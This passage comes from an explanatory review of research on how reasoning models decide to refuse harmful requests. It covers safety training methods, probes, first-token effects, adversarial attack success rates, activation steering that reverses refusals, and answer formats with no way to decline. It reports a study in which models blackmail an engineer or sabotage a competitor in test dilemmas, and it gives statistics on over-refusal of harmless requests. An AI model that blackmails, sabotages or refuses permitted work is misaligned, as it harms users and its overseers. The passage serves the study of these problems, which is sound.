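On average, the trained model's token probabilities were closer to the original chat model's on unsafe answers than on safe ones. The two models' activations at the end of the answer were also more alike on unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang infer that unsafe answers come from the original model's behaviour, which the training suppressed but did not remove.

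They used this to pick, from eight sampled answers, the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. On three benchmarks, this reduced the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on average after fine-tuning, and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores in mathematics by about 8% and in general knowledge by about 11%. Picking the answer the model was most certain of raised the attack success rate by 46% to 87%. The trained models were apparently more confident when they complied than when they refused.

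The evidence that unsafe answers come from the original model is correlational and has another possible explanation. The original models were ordinary chat models without reasoning training, so a long safety analysis ending in a refusal will differ from their usual output more than a helpful answer does, wherever that answer comes from. The same safety classifier also supplied the training reward and judged the results.

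It is uncertain how far the findings apply to o1. OpenAI generated the reasoning with a model of the same type as the one it trained, while the small models had to imitate a different model's reasoning, and a larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. OpenAI also used far more reinforcement learning than these experiments could. But Wang, Qin and colleagues saw early failures consistent with the finding that a model can learn the form of safety reasoning without reliably acting on it.

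### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

If a model's answer can depart from its own reasoning, developers could reward it for keeping the two consistent. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, do this after a warm-up stage in which the model learns to assess a request, identify any malicious intent, explain its conclusion, refuse and suggest an alternative. For each harmful request, the reward is

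$$R = R_{\text{assess}} + \alpha_1 R_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{consistent}} + \alpha_3 R_{\text{useful}}$$

The first term rewards an explicit safety assessment in the reasoning. The other terms reward the absence of harmful content in the reasoning and the answer, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and constructive advice in the answer. The $\alpha$s set the relative weights of the terms.

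Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics or programming, a loss that researchers call the *safety tax*. To avoid it, Sun and colleagues compute two gradients at each step: $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for general reasoning. If the two conflict, so that $g_s \cdot g_r < 0$, they replace the safety gradient with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

This removes the part of the safety update that would undo progress on reasoning. For example, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.5, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(0, 1)$. The correction protects reasoning only approximately, for small training steps, and a severe conflict can remove much of the safety update. Sun and colleagues therefore select reasoning examples that conflict with the safety update as little as possible. They report better safety, few mistaken refusals and no loss of general reasoning in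 models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters.

Training with *SAVeR²* changes the written assessment as well as the refusal, which probably explains why its effect on the model's probabilities extends across token positions instead of fading after the opening. The effect can extend that far only if the model has room to write. A format without a refusal option would also undermine the consistency reward, because no permitted answer would be consistent with an assessment that the request is malicious.

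### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment, but the model still chose between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues show that this choice could be brittle, using two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic device from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 worked through the calculation without considering danger. Deliberation did not help because the safety rules never came up in its reasoning. The second version was blunter, so o3's reasoning included the policy on weapons, and it refused.

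For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this choice with *safe completions*, which focus on the harm in the answer rather than the user's apparent intent. Fine-tuning still uses reasoning about written rules, but the model now learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and safe alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward described earlier, the product of a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$. Both scores are based only on the prompt and the final answer, so the reward affects the reasoning only through the answer that the reasoning leads to.

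Yuan and colleagues tested the change by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. Both models reasoned before answering, so the comparison shows the effect of changing what OpenAI rewards but not whether reasoning helps. On about 9,000 prompts based on real ChatGPT use, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe when it was clearly harmless or malicious. Its safe responses to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model simply refused. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with crime, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

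The remaining failures tended to be less severe. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions with a biological risk, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways, but the controlled experiment showed the same trend.

This reward could favour a polite refusal in conversation but a harmful choice in a lettered question, as some invented numbers show. In prose, a good refusal might get $s = 1$ for safety and $h = 0.6$ for its explanation and alternatives, a reward of 0.6. The letter E for "I decline" is just as safe but offers no explanation or alternative, so it might get $h = 0.1$ and a reward of only 0.1. If the grader considers "B", which names the tool, only mildly harmful because it reveals so little, that answer might get $s = 0.5$ and $h = 0.9$, a reward of 0.45.

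OpenAI's policy avoids this result for a burglar who admits his purpose. The model should refuse when a user clearly expresses an intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. A grader that applies this rule would give "B" a safety score of 0, so E would earn the higher reward. The problem is more likely to arise when the user's purpose is unclear. Under the policy, the decision then depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, which may be hard for a grader to judge from a single letter.

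### Training on reasons

Training on reasons can help even without a hidden reasoning trace. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional workplace dilemmas. In these tests, the model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a competitor. A model that misbehaves does so on its own initiative, not at a user's request, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusal.

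The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it faced a similar dilemma and behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with an instruction in the system prompt to think about ethics and established rules. They removed this instruction before training, much as OpenAI removes its safety rules. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it more often explained why. Training on the second set reduced misconduct to about 3%, and the pattern held when the sets were equal in size.

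Another dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, also worked even though it looked quite unlike the tests. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the model as much as about 85 million tokens of the workplace dilemmas, lowering its misconduct rate to around 1%. This result depended heavily on the quality of the explanations. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader set of alignment tests, so it had learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

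Kutasov and colleagues also made a simple change to reinforcement learning, adding descriptions of tools the model never needed to harmful chat requests and varying the system prompts. Behaviour in the workplace dilemmas then improved faster. This suggests that safety training may carry over better from chat to tool use if the model sees tools during training, even when it doesn't need them.

Claude's hidden reasoning was turned off for every dataset in the comparison of demonstrations and reasons, so the "reasons" were explanations in the visible response. That makes it harder to credit the improvement to long hidden reasoning. Kim and Kim's results also suggest this, since their models learned to refuse from explanations and had no hidden reasoning either. But Claude could still write before it acted. In one sample, the model trained on advice lists five options, including blackmail, and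 considers each before deciding. The experiments therefore don't show whether training on reasons would improve an answer that the model must give before writing any reasoning.

In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues aim to build the benefits of deliberation into a model's weights so that it no longer has to write out its safety reasoning, partly because that text can leak harmful information. Such a method would matter most for one-letter answers, where the model may have no room to reason in words.

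## Whether the reasoning changes the decision or follows it

Suppose a reasoning model writes 400 words about the burglar's request before it answers. It mentions that locksmiths publish this kind of information, then that the house belongs to someone else, and then it refuses. The reasoning may have produced the refusal, or the model may have been set to refuse before it started, whatever it went on to write.

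The most detailed evidence that the reasoning follows the decision comes from Ri and colleagues, who tested four open-weight reasoning models in June 2026: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that these models deliberate about safety much less than their reasoning suggests.

### Predicting the outcome at the first token

They gave the models 2,500 harmful requests, most of them adversarial prompts, and 6,750 harmless requests that sound alarming. They recorded whether each final answer was a refusal, then trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the activations at the first token of the reasoning. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, and its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%.

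A classifier given only the first token scored close to chance in three models and reached an AUROC of only 0.60 in GPT-OSS. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points along the user's request. The probes predicted poorly until near the end, where their accuracy rose sharply.

To follow the signal through the reasoning, they compared the activations of traces that ended in refusal ($R$) with those that ended in compliance ($C$):

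$$J(t) = \frac{\|\mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t)\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' average activations at position $t$, and the denominator is the spread within the groups. The ratio started high, fell through the middle of the reasoning and rose again at the end. Five other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. In the middle of a trace, activations reflect whatever the current sentence is about, which increases the spread within each group, so the ratio can fall even if the decision has not become less certain.

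### Why a predictable outcome can still depend on the reasoning

The later text can affect the decision even when a probe predicts that decision accurately before the text is written. Suppose the burglar's request almost always leads the model to write "he plans to rob his neighbour", and this sentence makes the model refuse. A probe could then predict the refusal from the request alone, even though removing the sentence would change the answer.

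Many requests, such as one from a burglar who states his plan openly, need no deliberation, so we should expect an early signal of the decision in these cases. Ri and colleagues accept this and do not treat early predictability as a failure by itself. They point to similar research on reasoning problems, where probes can often predict the final answer at the start for easy questions but do much worse on hard ones.

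Early signals can also differ in what they represent. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of a medical language model, derived verbal "thoughts" from the model as it processed each request. Safety concerns appeared before the answer began in 11 of 14 requests that the model refused and in none of 20 harmless ones, but also in six harmful requests that it answered. Signs of an actual refusal mostly emerged once the model was writing. The early signal therefore marked a sensitive request without predicting the response. The probe in Ri and colleagues' paper must have detected something more, since it could also tell refusals from answers among harmful requests alone.

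### How much remains open once the reasoning has begun

A better test is to stop the reasoning partway and see how much the outcome still varies. For each request, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces, cut them at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If $q$ is the share of those eight answers that refuse, the *continuation variance* is the average over traces of

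$$4q(1-q)$$

If all eight answers refuse, $q = 1$ and the value is 0. If seven refuse, it is $4 \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{8} \approx 0.44$, and an even split gives 1. If every answer were a fair coin toss, the average would be 0.875, because eight tosses often split unevenly. In all four models, the measured value was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning, and fell further after that.

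An average of 0.2 can describe quite different situations. Each cut might have about a 6% chance of producing the less likely outcome. Or the outcome might be certain at about 77% of the cuts and undecided at the other 23%, with both outcomes equally likely.

The measure also depends on what the model does after the cut. If it continues reasoning, a low variance means the rest of the reasoning rarely matters. If it has to answer immediately, all eight answers might be refusals after 20% of the reasoning and compliant after 100%. The variance would be zero both times, even though the reasoning in between had reversed the decision.

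Even a value of zero would not show that the model had decided before it began to reason. Let $z$ be 1 if the model refuses a given request and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q_r$ be the probability of refusal after the reasoning $r$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(z) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[q_r(1-q_r)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_r(q_r)$$

The first term is the variation that remains once the reasoning is written, and continuation variance measures four times this term. The second is the variation between reasoning traces. If half the traces for the burglar's question always lead to a refusal and half always lead to help, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25, because the outcome depends entirely on which trace the model writes.

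Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) compared these two sources of variation in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They gave four models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. They sampled five reasoning traces for each request and five answers for each trace. A judge scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

Scores varied less among answers that shared a trace than among all answers to a request. In GPT-OSS, the standard deviation among answers that shared a trace was only 0.003. Every model had some requests on which its answers split almost evenly between refusal and compliance, but answers that shared a trace nearly always agreed.

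This is causal evidence, because when the same model runs twice on the same prompt, only the sampled text can differ, so that text must account for any difference in outcome. The evidence is also compatible with the low continuation variance that Ri and colleagues found. The outcome seldom changes once the reasoning is under way, but for some requests the early reasoning determines the outcome.

### The first words of the reasoning

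To find out where in the reasoning this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests whose outcome depended heavily on the trace. They kept the first sentence of a trace and had the model write the rest ten times, then kept the first two sentences, and so on.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from its larger reasoning model, R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. For one request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the reasoning opened with the model trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it opened by noting that someone is asking about the crime. This difference in point of view does not fully explain the scores, because another opening in which the model tries to work out an answer scored only 0.18. A second model trained on R1's output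 responded to the same openings in broadly the same way, so both may have learned these associations from R1.

This looks like shallow alignment moved from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning. In GPT-OSS, however, the outcome developed more gradually over the reasoning trace.

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three reasoning models distilled from R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal directions taken from the chat models. The refusal signal was similar in both while they processed a harmful request. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

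Some of this drop is to be expected, because at that token a chat model is starting to write "I'm sorry", while a reasoning model is starting its reasoning and may refuse hundreds of tokens later. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that nearly all responses from two of these models began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused.

Their interventions are more informative. When they made the reasoning start with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 37% to 4% in the 8B model and from 49% to 20% in the 7B model. Longer phrases were not consistently better. They then trained an artificial token for this position, which lowered the rates to 2% and 5%. A token trained the same way but placed at the start of the user's prompt gave no protection.

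The trained token also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 5% to 12% in the 8B model and from 13% to 37% in the 7B model. It protected less well against adversarial prompts, perhaps because these can disguise the harm before the reasoning starts.

These results can be consistent with the finding that the first word predicts almost nothing. If nearly every trace begins with "Okay", that word cannot distinguish refusals from answers, even if replacing it would make a large difference. Likewise, a reasoning model can have a weaker refusal signal than a chat model, and that signal can still be stronger for the requests the reasoning model refuses than for those it answers.

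A new first token could affect the answer directly or through the reasoning that follows it. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes by steering the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. With the new reasoning kept, 48% of this effect remained after steering stopped. In this model, then, written reasoning can make a refusal harder to reverse and can also carry a changed decision to the answer.

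### Arguments later in the reasoning

The reasoning might still look more deliberate than it is. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance at least once.

For each change, they sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after it. They defined its effect as

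$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}})$$

where $q$ is the refusal rate and $s$ is $+1$ for a change towards refusal and $-1$ for a change towards compliance. A positive $\Delta$ means that the outcome moved in the direction the text suggested. Suppose the model writes that the burglar means to steal, and then that information about locks is public anyway. If the refusal rate is 98% before the second thought and 97% after it, $\Delta$ is only 0.01.

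Most changes, 71% to 92% depending on the model, likewise had no significant effect, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. With 100 answers on each side, a shift from 50% to 60% would usually not count as significant, so some of these changes may have had modest effects. Of the changes that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. On average, there was roughly one such change in every 5 to 11 traces.

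Counting how often a trace switches between favoring compliance and favoring refusal misses any effect of reasoning that supports one outcome throughout. If a trace contains only objections to the burglary, the count is zero, but removing the trace might still make a refusal easier to overturn, as it did in the steering experiment.

### Turning the reasoning on and off

In a simpler comparison, Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning and 32 without, and checked whether the majority of each set refused. Across the models and the two kinds of request, the majority decision was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of requests.

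A change in up to 30% of cases is large enough to show that the reasoning had some effect. But no model became better at handling both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both kinds, while GPT-OSS refused more of both. Phi was a mild exception when the researchers counted even small shifts.

Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Better reasoning would raise the score of the burglar's request and lower the score of a locked-out homeowner's. In these models, reasoning seems mostly to have moved the threshold, which improves the response to one request but worsens the response to the other.

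Ri and colleagues also tested existing methods for making models reason about safety. One starts the reasoning with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." The table shows results without and with this sentence.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 68.2% | 6.0%, 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 30.7% | 21.2%, 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 31.9% | 38.5%, 71.9% |
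| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5%, 22.5% | 44.9%, 48.8% |

The reminder made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The harmless requests tested here are unusually difficult, however, and GPT-OSS refused only 7.9% of those in XSTest, a milder set. The reminder also made the reasoning more one-sided. In Olmo, it reduced changes of side that affected the outcome from 0.19 to 0.03 per trace.

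Training on safety reasoning produced larger shifts, but usually with the same kind of trade-off. One method cut Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another had the reverse effect on GPT-OSS, cutting its refusals of harmless requests from 44.9% to 14.8% while raising its compliance with harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%.

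For commercial models, the best public evidence would be a developer's comparison of the same model with and without reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4.1 refused harmful requests slightly more reliably than Opus 4, both with and without extended thinking. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later card, gives Opus 4.5's refusal rate on harmless requests as 0.23% and says extended thinking raised it. The change is in the same direction as in GPT-OSS, though the rate is very low.

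Newer cards can't be used for this comparison because they pool the two settings. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the pooled share of harmless responses to harmful requests was 96.3% through the programming interface, and the share on the Claude website, where the model always thinks, was 98.5%. But the website also adds safety instructions to the prompt, so the difference may not come from the thinking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), users cannot turn that model's thinking off.

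### Whether longer reasoning is safer

DeepSeek-R1 gave researchers an early reason to doubt that more reasoning makes a model safer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found R1 more vulnerable than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, although the two also differ in training. R1 could not control the length of its own reasoning, so researchers have to vary it from outside. In *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found that longer outputs sometimes helped R1 correct itself, but also made some kinds of adversarial prompt more effective. They recommend adjusting the length to the situation.

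*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning limited to between 1,024 tokens and fewer than ten, and with reasoning switched off. On ordinary harmful requests, attack success fell fairly steadily as the reasoning became shorter and was lowest with no reasoning. On adversarial prompts, attack success stayed high at limits down to about 32 tokens and dropped steeply below that. These results show a negative correlation between reasoning length and safety, although the paper describes it as positive.

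Most of the models that Ri and colleagues tested tended to fulfil more requests of both kinds as they completed more of their reasoning, while GPT-OSS refused more of both. Forcing the models to reason past their usual stopping point made little further difference. There is also evidence that long stretches of irrelevant reasoning can weaken refusal.

A lower attack success rate after shorter reasoning does not always mean that the model has refused. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) saw why in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested ways of making reasoning models more efficient without shortening the reasoning, by storing the weights less precisely, removing some of them, or compressing the model's memory of earlier tokens.

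Compressing the memory of an R1-distilled Llama model lowered the harmfulness of its answers to one set of adversarial prompts from 2.92 to 0.78 on a six-point scale. But its score on a mathematics competition also fell from 46.7% to 20.0%. Across the models tested, memory compression tended to reduce refusals and produce many more failed attempts to comply. Cutting a model's reasoning short could have a similar effect, so a study of reasoning length should count failed attempts separately from refusals.

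Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly, which may not have the same effect as cutting its reasoning off. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* that this training often made models less safe or otherwise less trustworthy, though how much depended on the method. Unlike cutting off a trace, training changes the model's weights, so it can damage what earlier safety training put into them. A version of preference training that took alignment into account shortened reasoning by 19.3% with a much smaller loss of trustworthiness, so shorter reasoning does not have to be less safe.

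### How this fits with the gains from deliberative alignment

OpenAI reported that o1, which it trained to reason over written safety rules, was safer on text requests than GPT-4o and refused slightly fewer harmless ones. Several factors could explain why this result differs from the weak effects of reasoning in open-weight models.

One factor is how developers trained the models. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment. It was the only one of the four models in Ri and colleagues' paper that clearly fulfilled fewer harmful requests when it reasoned, and its decisions formed more gradually than those of the distilled Llama model. We would expect both results if deliberative alignment gives the reasoning a larger role. But this is one model, and its reasoning also increased over-refusal.

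The gain also depends on how difficult the requests are. GPT-4o already handled OpenAI's standard harmful requests almost perfectly, so the gain came mainly from harder ones. An average over thousands of requests can hide a large benefit for the few that the model has to work out, such as encoded messages.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Ri and colleagues deliberately used hard, mostly adversarial requests and could still predict the outcome early. Some of those outcomes may have been predictable failures. Qwen fulfilled 87% of the harmful requests, and an adversarial prompt that hides the danger at the start may keep it hidden throughout the reasoning. OpenAI's o3 failed this way when a question about a pyrotechnic device looked like an engineering exercise. To test this explanation, a researcher could sort requests by how many steps it takes to see the harm and measure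 the effect of reasoning in each group.

The two lines of research also measure different effects. Let $H_0$ be the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils before it trains on safety reasoning, answering directly. Let $H_1$ be the share after that training with its reasoning switched off, and $H_2$ the share with its reasoning on. Then

$$H_0 - H_2 = (H_0 - H_1) + (H_1 - H_2)$$

Suppose the three rates are 40%, 15% and 10%. Training on safety reasoning then accounts for 25 points of the 30-point drop, and writing out the reasoning before answering accounts for the other 5. A developer could truthfully report a large gain from the whole method even if a researcher found only a small gain from switching the reasoning on.

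Kim and Kim provide evidence that training can have a larger effect than reasoning before answering, at least on over-refusal. They added "Let's think step by step" to each test prompt for their models trained on refusal statements, rationales or both. This barely changed how many harmless questions the models answered, and the models trained only on rationales kept their advantage. However, these are ordinary chat models, and a generic instruction to think is much weaker than training a model to reason about safety rules.

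Training on written reasoning could improve a model's immediate judgement. To predict the sentence "he plans to rob his neighbour", the model has to draw that information from the request, so training adjusts how it represents the request as well as what it writes next. If this works well, a probe should be able to predict the right decision at the first token, and early predictability would be a sign that the training worked.

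The results of Ri and colleagues give this idea only limited support. Training models on their own safety reasoning changed early predictability little, while training them on reasoning from elsewhere lowered the AUROC by 0.11 on average. Neither kind of training consistently improved the balance between harmful compliance and over-refusal.

They also scored only final answers in prose, where a model can refuse with or without reasoning. The burglar's multiple-choice question could give a different result. Suppose that without reasoning the model refuses him 95% of the time in prose but chooses E, "I decline", only 1% of the time, because it was trained to start refusals with "I'm sorry". If it first writes that it should decline, both rates might rise to 98%. The same reasoning would then increase refusals by three percentage points in prose and by 97 in multiple choice.

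## Ways to let a model decline inside a short or fixed format

Reasoning cannot make the model refuse the burglar if every answer that the software permits names a tool. Let $A$ be the set of permitted answers and $D$ the answers in $A$ that decline. When the model writes reasoning $r$ first, its probability of declining is

$$P(\text{decline} \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x) \sum_{a \in D} P(a \mid x, r)$$

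If $D$ is empty, this is zero whatever the model has written.

The table follows the burglar's question through the four combinations of reasoning and refusal option, with software enforcing the format.

| Reasoning first | Refusal option | What the model does | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Picks from A to D at once | Always names a tool |
| Yes | No | Writes that he plans to rob his neighbour, then picks from A to D | Always names a tool, perhaps a worse one |
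| No | Yes | Picks from A to E at once, where E means "I decline" | Seldom picks E, if training taught it to refuse only in words |
| Yes | Yes | Writes that it should decline, then picks from A to E | Usually picks E, if its letter follows its reasoning |

The predictions about E could be wrong. If the model picked E 95% of the time without any reasoning, the lack of that option would explain most of the harmful letters, and reasoning would add little. If it seldom picked E even after writing that it should decline, developers would have to train the model's choice of letter directly. The second result is possible, since reasoning changed few decisions in Ri and colleagues' experiments. The locked-out homeowner's question should go through the same four conditions as a control.

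A model with no way to decline might name the slowest tool on purpose. This would protect the neighbour a little, but nobody reading the letter could tell it from a mistake. A homeowner whom the model had misjudged would get bad advice with no warning.

### A decline value in the schema

The simplest design adds a value such as "declined" to the permitted answers. A schema can also let the form of the answer depend on the decision. Google's *Structured outputs*, a guide for Gemini developers, shows this with a spam filter whose "decision" field takes one of two forms, each with its own subfields. For the burglar's question, a developer could permit `{"result": {"status": "declined"}}` and `{"result": {"status": "answered", "tool": "B"}}`. The first form has no tool field, so a model that declines doesn't have to name a tool.

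OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent content to do so. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence instead. This advice concerns unrelated input, but the model is under the same pressure to fill in the schema when the input is harmful. For refusals, an explicit "declined" is clearer than an empty value, which could also mean that none of the available tools could do the task.

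The program that reads the answer has to recognise the value that signals a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude may return a permitted value with different capitalisation, typically in a word that follows a space. "I decline" could therefore arrive as "I Decline", and a program that checks for the exact string would miss the refusal.

### What happens when a commercial model refuses

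In the earlier masking example, the software turned a 90% chance of refusing into a confident choice between two letters. OpenAI and Anthropic let their models refuse even if the developer's schema contains no decline value.

OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field called `refusal`, because the message may not fit the schema. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI's announcement of the feature, describes this field as a way for programs to detect refusals automatically. Anthropic reports a refusal through the *stop reason*, a code for why the output ended. Anthropic's refusal message takes precedence over the schema, so the output may not match the required format.

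The trigger for the exit is less clear. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals by output classifiers, which set the stop reason, from refusals that Claude writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text. If a mask blocks every refusal word, the refusal message must come from another source, such as a classifier or an extra branch that the mask permits. A classifier that reads only the output may find little to detect in the letter "B", although one that reads the prompt would still have the burglar's own words.

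Google's safety filters work separately from the model. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked request to the Gemini API fails with an error and returns no content. On Google's cloud platform, a block clears the content field, according to *Safety and content filters*. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, although protections against core harms such as child endangerment always apply. A developer who keeps the defaults therefore has a strong reason to include a decline value.

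An experimenter who offers a commercial model only options A to D through an interface with these exits may not have removed its option to refuse. If the scoring script reads only the answer field, it may discard refusals as invalid outputs and make the model look more compliant than it was.

### A reasoning field before the answer

A developer can ask for a short assessment in the same schema as the answer. The assessment has to come before the answer, because text written afterwards can't change it. OpenAI produces fields in the order of the schema, and so does Google on its cloud platform, according to Google's *Structured output*. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones. If a developer lists an optional "assessment" before a required "tool", Claude writes the tool first and then an assessment that looks like deliberation but only justifies the choice.

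Anthropic also warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may itself cause a refusal, which it calls `reasoning_extraction`, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. An experimenter who counted these refusals as caution about burglary would overestimate the benefit of the reasoning field. Hidden reasoning avoids both problems because Anthropic applies the schema only to Claude's direct output, not to its thinking.

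### Permission to make no tool call

The assistant that controls the neighbour's lock can decline by making no call, which is the equivalent of E. Leaving that option open is far from sufficient. Most of the models that made forbidden calls in earlier experiments could already do this, though safety reminders made them decline more often.

If a developer needs the model to call a tool every time, one of the tools could be `decline_request(reason="...")`, which only records the reason. The model could then decline in the same format it uses to act. This might help models that have learned to treat a list of tools as a cue to call one, though it could also lead them to call the decline tool for harmless requests.

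### Giving the decision its own place in training

*ShallowDefend*, which came out in October 2026, trains a model to write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision, then the reply. In one version, the decision is a single label, COMPLY or REFUSE. The researchers built their training conversations from requests they already knew to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can provide the reward:

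$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the label is correct and the reply is not empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second condition stops the model from earning the reward by writing only REFUSE. No judge has to read the reply. Half of the training conversations were harmful and half were harmless. The harmful ones spread a request over several turns. The table gives results for two 8-billion-parameter models. XSTest and XSB contain harmless requests that look harmful.

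| Model and condition | Safe replies to harmful conversations | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to use the format | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to use the format | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
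| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Asking for the format helped even without training, especially in Qwen. Training made both models much safer, but the trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, so part of the safety gain may come from a general reluctance to answer.

To test whether the decision controls the reply, the researchers replaced the decision in 104 harmful conversations. When they wrote in REFUSE, even the untrained models gave only safe replies. The untrained models became drastically less safe when the decision was COMPLY, while the trained models stayed far safer. The decision therefore strongly affects the reply, but training also made the replies more cautious.

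The researchers also trained Llama without the decision line or without the assessment. Removing the decision line reduced safety the most, and on adversarial conversations written by people it left the model less safe than the original. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly increased refusals of harmless requests. REFUSE is itself a short, fixed label, so a model can evidently learn to decline through one, and a sentence of assessment beforehand seems to help it avoid refusing harmless requests.

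A method from March 2026 called PreSafe, which *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* introduces, trains the decision before any reasoning. Its starting point is that the DeepSeek-R1 models tested were much safer with their reasoning switched off. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers record which requests a safer model refuses. This can be the same model with reasoning off.
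2. They train a small classifier to predict those refusals. For each request $j$ in a larger set, it gives a refusal probability $p'_j$.
3. They attach a linear layer to the reasoning model's activations on the prompt and train the two together so that the layer's prediction $p_j$ matches $p'_j$.
4. They remove the classifier and the added layer, and keep the changed model.

The full training loss is

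$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{BCE}(p_j, p'_j)$$

where BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of the error in a predicted probability, $M$ is the number of requests and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the safety signal. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason about the others.

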